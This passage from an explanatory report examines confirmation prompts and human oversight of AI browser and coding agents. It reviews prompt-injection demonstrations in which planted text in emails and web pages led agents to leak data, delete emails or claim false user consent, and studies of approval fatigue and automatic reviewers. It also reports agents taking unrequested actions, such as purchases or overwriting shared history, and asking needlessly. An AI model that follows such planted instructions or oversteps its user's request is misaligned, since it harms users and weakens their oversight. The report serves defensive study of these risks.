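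In September another firm, Forever Security, described a related weakness in five products, including Claude in Chrome, Comet and Edge. An attacker could use it only if the victim had already installed a malicious browser extension. Google had fixed the weakness in its product in January and Microsoft in July, but The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) notes that the findings on Claude, Comet and the browser Opera Neon rest on Forever Security's own account. Anthropic paid the firm a $600 bounty, and Perplexity paid it $7,000.

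Vendors disagree about which of these reports describe a bug. Zenity's Black Hat demonstrations covered Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Copilot in Edge. It told all five companies beforehand, and some released fixes while others defended the behaviour. University of Washington researchers also got mixed responses to a June 2026 study of agentic browsers. Perplexity and OpenAI declined their report, Anthropic and Firefox didn't respond, and Google, Microsoft and Brave discussed the findings with them. The researchers knew of no clear way to fix the problems without removing some of the browsers' abilities. Firefox with its AI Mode was the least risky browser they tested and also the least capable.

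A company may decline a report without being careless. If it believes that no one can rule out prompt injection, it may see each new example as a case of a known limitation and work on general defences instead. But then there is no date after which users know the problem is gone, as there normally is after a bug report.

### What failed in each case

The confirmation prompt failed in four different ways, and some cases involve more than one of them.

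| What failed | Cases | Later rules that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent didn't treat the action as consequential | Operator typing private details; Comet opening webmail and passing on what it found | OpenAI counts typing sensitive data as sending it; Claude needs permission to enter such data; Comet pauses before opening personal accounts |
| The agent believed it already had consent | The false message from the user in Trail of Bits' audit; probably Claude's deletions and Atlas's resignation letter | OpenAI accepts permission only from the user's direct instructions; Anthropic bans Claude from carrying out instructions in emails and web pages |
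| The prompt told the user too little | Operator's generic warning | OpenAI requires the agent to name the data, the recipient and the purpose before it discloses anything sensitive |
| Asking was switched off | Claude's deletions in autonomous mode; the Claude extension flaws in hands-off mode | Anthropic now offers automatic screening as an alternative, but has kept the hands-off mode for some users |

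Companies can most easily fix the rules about which actions need confirmation. Once OpenAI decided that typing an address into a form was a disclosure, it could add that to its policy, and a model that follows the policy will ask first. The agent still has to recognise sensitive text, which is easy with a phone number but harder with a paragraph summarising somebody's emails. New kinds of action that the rules don't cover will also keep appearing, as with Atlas and the other assistant.

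Mistaken consent is much harder to fix with a rule, because a misled model may treat a forbidden action as allowed. A firmer rule might help somewhat by making the model less likely to accept permission from a web page. A separate check of the action against the user's original request would probably have blocked Atlas's resignation letter.

If Claude deleted the emails because it was instructed not to ask in autonomous mode, a user could have prevented the loss by choosing another mode. If it did so because the attacker's email deceived it, it might have deleted them without asking in any mode that let the model decide whether to ask. Anthropic could have settled this by running the same attack with confirmations on, but it didn't publish such a test.

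OpenAI's rule about naming the data and the recipient is a good answer to vague prompts, but it covers only disclosures. Rehberger's generic dialogue was a warning about a possible attack, and for that the user needs to know which text is suspicious and what the agent was about to do because of it. Microsoft's question in Edge provides part of this information by naming the unexpected site. Even a clear prompt can cover more than the user expects. According to ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks as Hackers Could Abuse AI*, Zenity argued in January 2026 that the Claude extension's old "Ask before acting" mode relied largely on Claude keeping to a policy, so Claude might go beyond what the user had meant to approve.

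A vendor's confirmation rules can't protect a user who has turned them off, but the vendor can make that option harder to reach or remove it, as Anthropic seems to be doing in the merged version of Cowork. The extension flaws are also a reason to be cautious about automatic approval. The classifier used for automatic approval compares each action with what the user asked for, so it has much less information to use when something other than the user started the task. In the older default mode, the approval box would at least have surprised a user who hadn't asked for anything.

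The vendors haven't described the entries in the table's right-hand column as consequences of the demonstrations. OpenAI says its automated attacker prompted the December update, Anthropic says its new defences stopped the deletion email, and Perplexity says Trail of Bits helped it close gaps. All three statements concern specific attacks, and in them no vendor attributes a new confirmation rule to a demonstration.

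Brave's Shivan Kaul Sahib, who co-wrote the Comet report, says in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI implemented several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas. Atlas's logged-out mode resembles Brave's advice to keep an agent's browsing apart from the user's everyday browsing. But Brave also recommended asking before every email, and OpenAI's Operator was already supposed to do that in January 2025, half a year before Brave looked at Comet. OpenAI may have taken some of the ideas from Brave and had others already.

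### Limits of demonstrations as evidence

A demonstration shows that an attack can work, so it can refute a claim that an agent always asks for confirmation. It is weak evidence of how often the agent fails to ask, because testers choose what to publish and seldom count their attempts. Rehberger is a partial exception because he also described attacks that failed. His successful attacks showed that Operator could give away private data, and the failed ones showed that it usually stopped before submitting a form. He gave no totals, however, and warned that his examples were representative but not comprehensive.

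Details that seem unimportant can also affect whether an attack succeeds. One of Trail of Bits' attacks stopped working after the auditors made a trivial correction to it, because Comet then recognised it as fraudulent. Rehberger found that results varied with how he phrased his own request. A recording of one successful attack therefore doesn't show how often the attack works.

The reports are hard to check because vendors fix the problems quickly. Rehberger's attacks no longer worked by the time he published, and Trail of Bits' account appeared ten months after the audit. Operator and Atlas have both shut down, so nobody can repeat the tests run on them. Responsible testers rightly give the vendor time to respond, so the public usually reads about a product that has already changed. Fixes are just as hard to confirm from outside. Brave had full details of its own attack, tested twice after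 Perplexity's first fix, and still concluded too early that the problem was fixed.

The testers and their funders also have commercial interests. Brave markets its browser as safer and was building a rival agent when it examined Comet. Willison thought Brave was to some extent criticising Comet for a problem its own agent would share, since he expected that nobody could build such an agent safely. Zenity and Forever Security are security firms, so alarming findings help advertise their services. Perplexity paid for Trail of Bits' audit. Microsoft, which makes Edge, partly funded the University of Washington study. Anthropic and OpenAI each chose one of their own failures to publish and announced improved defences alongside it.

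These interests do not make the findings false. Perplexity confirmed Brave's report by fixing the flaw, and a recording of an agent sending out a login code is hard to dispute. The interests have more effect on which products get attention. Comet appears so often partly because a competitor and a hired auditor both examined it closely in 2025, so a browser with no published demonstrations is not necessarily safer.

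None of the five main cases had a real victim. The testers attacked their own accounts or simulated users, and they made sure the agent read the planted text. The tests therefore don't measure how likely an ordinary user is to come across such a page, which depends on how many attackers think it is worth the effort.

The biggest weakness of these tests as evidence about confirmation prompts is that most of the testers weren't studying them. They wanted to know whether they could take control of the agent, and stopped once they had. Only Rehberger recorded which prompts appeared, when, and how much they explained. He didn't have anyone else answer them, so even his tests can't show whether an ordinary user would have chosen "pause".

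## How people answer the prompts

A confirmation prompt protects users only if they read it and can tell whether to say yes. People who answer many prompts tend to approve them without reading, which security researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic and Perplexity call it a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

No company appears to have published how often users approve a browser agent's prompts. The closest public data come from Anthropic's Claude Code.

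### Approval rates in Claude Code

In manual mode, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. When Claude describes how it intends to do a task and asks for approval, users reject 39% of these plans.

Anthropic thinks the 97% approval rate suggests that many people approve by reflex. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber, in *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, treats the earlier 93% as an admission that human approval isn't working as a safeguard. But an approval rate alone can't show whether people are checking what they approve. If three of every 100 commands were harmful, users who stopped only those three would also approve 97%. Users may reject more plans simply because more of the plans are wrong.

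New Claude Code users approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of a February 2026 Anthropic study. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5%. They tend to step in when something seems unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. In the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic describes trust building steadily, but adds that some of the change may come from people adjusting a cautious default to suit themselves.

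Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry.

Many users turn the prompts off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off, and 62% of users have at some point turned them off or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the actions were approved automatically. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

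### A dangerous command among the safe ones

Anthropic also directly tested people's attention to permission prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and didn't tell them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

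The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is good evidence of fatigue, but fatigue is only part of the problem, because the testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands even early on.

The human reviewers would also have added very little to auto mode. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. If both had checked every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

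Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were probably less careful because they weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at risk, though knowing that someone was evaluating them should have made them more careful. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

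### From shell commands to purchases and emails

Browser agents that ask only before the last step should get better answers, because users see fewer prompts and can judge them more easily. Someone ordering shoes knows which shoes they wanted, whereas even a programmer can struggle to see what a line of shell code will do. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. Its participants supervised an agent on websites and almost always examined its action when it explicitly asked them to confirm, for example before placing an order.

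Claude in Chrome's manual mode is much closer to Claude Code, since it prompts users far more often. Prompts about sharing data may also resemble prompts to approve shell commands, because the dangerous part often isn't visible in the request.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so a user who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

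One study tested whether a better prompt would help. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions about email, document and purchasing requests, half of them malicious. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Malicious requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
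| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The best prompt more than halved the number of mistaken approvals. Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. The further gain from organising that information could be due to chance, because each group had only 20 people. Volunteers who saw the clearest prompt still approved about a quarter of the malicious requests, even though such requests were far more common than in real life and should have kept them suspicious.

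Good prompts also take time to read, about 33 seconds each. Thirty of them would take nearly 17 minutes, and many people would rather do the task themselves. Explaining actions this thoroughly is therefore practical only if the agent rarely asks for confirmation.

### Watching an agent work

Some of these products have relied on the user to notice trouble without a prompt. Tang's team studied this with 16 kinds of dark pattern, page designs that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box. They compared people who did the tasks themselves with people who supervised an agent and could stop it.

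Supervised agents avoided the trap more often than people working alone for ten of the patterns, equally often for four and less often for two. The biggest gain was with pre-ticked boxes, which people working alone caught 33% of the time and supervisors 80%. Supervisors often succeeded by ending the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, without identifying the trick. That is a sensible way to avoid harm, but it leaves the task unfinished.

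Supervisors also tended to look only at what the agent was looking at. One participant said of a product the agent had picked, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent made its choices. A prompt before payment can't fully correct this, because the user sees the chosen item and its price but not a cheaper one that was on the same page.

People do much worse when an attacker controls the agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 participants work with compromised agents in nine realistic scenarios. In one, a hidden note in a résumé biased a hiring assistant. In another, a malicious email led a mail assistant to steal data and delete the evidence. Only 8.6% of participants perceived the attack, and 2.7% correctly identified it, although three-quarters had said they were confident about spotting AI risks.

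Warnings didn't always help. Li's team found that they often increased trust in the agent because people took them as a sign of openness. The warnings that worked interrupted the task and were quick to check. Operator's generic warning interrupted the task but gave the user nothing to check.

*The Obvious Invisible Threat*, which tested 39 people and six agents on 234 adversarial pages, also found that many attacks planted in the text of web pages fooled people as well as agents. Human supervision is therefore a weak safeguard against these attacks.

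Reviewing a plan may be a better use of attention than approving each action. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites using four strategies. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but users' ability to stop a bad action once it appeared didn't improve as much. Claude Code users also reject 39% of plans. Together, these findings favour the plan approval in Claude in Chrome's older side panel, although a plan doesn't help with an attack the agent meets later.

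More activity or confidence doesn't indicate better supervision. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing coding agents ran tests and inspected the output, but missed hidden defects because they never ran the check that would have exposed them. They were about equally confident whether or not they found the defect.

### Complaints about being asked

Criticism of Operator's confirmations began as soon as OpenAI released the agent. Futurism wrote that having to approve important steps "throws a wrench into the premise" of an agent that acts for its user, and asked how useful such a product could be. The one user it quoted instead complained that Operator was too slow and "didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to".

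Other studies also found that agents can check in too little or too much. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people use three agents, including ChatGPT agent. Seven disliked finding out only at the end that the work had gone wrong, and one said that if they had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself". Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, observe that web agents both continue past critical decisions without asking and request unnecessary confirmation. Their records of 400 browsing sessions show four patterns of use, from hands-off supervision to hands-on oversight, so no single frequency of asking is likely to suit everyone.

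Zhou's team then built a model that times its checks with the user to minimise the expected total time for a task. Each check takes time, but a mistake found late means redoing more steps. In a test with 48 people, 39 preferred these checks to a single one at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. The checks were meant to find errors early, not to get consent for a payment or an email, but they show that a well-placed question can save the user time.

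### The case for fewer prompts

Anthropic first wanted its agents to ask for approval less often for convenience, since users can't start a large task and walk away if they have to approve actions frequently. It later cited productivity and safety as well. It reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, though heavier users may have been more likely to adopt it.

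Safety is the stronger argument against needless prompts. If people have limited attention, each one leaves less for the prompt that matters. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that beyond a certain point, asking more often makes the system less safe. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests until they stop reading. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends saving human attention for when the action is hard to reverse, the agent is uncertain, or other people would be affected.

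People don't necessarily use the saved attention well. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

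One group had to approve all 18 actions. For a second group, an AI reviewer let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. A third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private data.

| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% |
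| An AI reviewer, then the user | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The AI reviewer removed nearly half of the prompts, but the users who got fewer prompts were no better at refusing. The whole study took about 11 minutes, so fatigue had little time to build up, and the gap between the first two groups may be due to chance. Some approvals were also reasonable, such as letting the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which most people allowed and may well have wanted.

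Members of the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when the assistant asked. Yan recruited extra people only for this group, so the comparison isn't fully random. All three groups reported a high sense of control, so this feeling was a poor guide to how much they had blocked.

### What software gives up when it answers for the user

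In an early Anthropic test, auto mode's classifier let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had done more than the user wanted, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic wrote that for people who approve every action carefully, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". It later claimed that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure, but it was comparing auto mode with typical users, so someone who reads every prompt may still be safer without it.

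In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. In one case, a user asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In a browser, a classifier might similarly treat "sort out my refund" as permission to accept store credit. A person answering a prompt can still make a bad decision, but their answer shows whether they agreed.

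Critics also worry that the same web page could fool both the agent and its reviewer. In Claude Code, Anthropic deals with this by showing the reviewing classifier only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It removes the web pages and files Claude has read, as well as Claude's explanations, which might lead the classifier to a bad decision. The browser version of the classifier can also see the latest screenshot, so the objection is stronger there.

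An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs gives some idea of how much an automatic reviewer helps against attacks. The firm gave Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents the same browser tools and ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. Auto-review cut the success rate of attacks against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by about 70%, from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models without auto mode, and none succeeded with it, so Anthropic's reviewer had almost no successful attacks to prevent.

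Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. People chose their own mode, and flagged sessions aren't typical, so the mode may not explain the difference.

Anthropic's approval data cover only Claude Code, but in October 2026 the company announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The case for automatic review is weaker outside programming, because a reviewer that knows little about the user can recognise a command that wipes a database but can't tell that an email is addressed to the wrong person.

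Some programmers make a similar distinction. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all of his own coding, but switches back to approving by hand when Claude comments on other teams' work. Hossain's team suggests that the software itself do something similar, blocking clear violations but referring uncertain cases to the user and stating what evidence is missing. In their tests, the software on its own cut harmful actions from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks on one agent, and from 58 to 7 on another.

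### Who is responsible for an approved action

According to Anthropic's help pages, users are responsible for all actions Claude takes on their behalf. This is fair for a payment the user saw and approved, but much harder to defend in automatic mode, where the user may never have seen the action and Anthropic justifies not asking for confirmation by pointing out that users are bad at answering the prompts.

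Anthropic's position has some merit. The user decides which accounts the agent can reach and how specific to make the request, and a company that had to pay for every mistake would probably ask users to confirm everything or withdraw the product. But Anthropic chooses the default and builds the reviewer, and users can only pick from the modes it offers.

OpenAI described confirmations more modestly, as speed bumps for attackers, but they work only if the user notices the attack while the agent waits. When OpenAI launched Atlas, Willison wrote that the main defence seemed to be "expecting the user to carefully watch what agent mode is doing at all times". The next day, OpenAI's security chief listed several other defences, including training and attack detection, but Willison wasn't persuaded. He wrote that he would lend a trusted friend his logged-in browser because the friend would face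 social consequences for abusing it, but that an AI system can't be held accountable in that way.

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues more generally that companies treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources to supervise. It says users risk becoming "liability sponges" unless they can understand the system, see what it does, control it and step in in time. Most people in Li's study lacked at least the second of these abilities, because they couldn't see that someone had tampered with their agent.

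Tang's team wants companies to settle who is liable before anything goes wrong. They note that existing consumer protection rules deal mainly with people who have been deceived, so there is little precedent for cases in which a website deceives the agent. They also want each confirmation to come with a record of what the agent inspected and which options it considered. In a dispute about a hotel booking, for example, the record could show whether the agent had seen the cancellation fee and left it out of the prompt.
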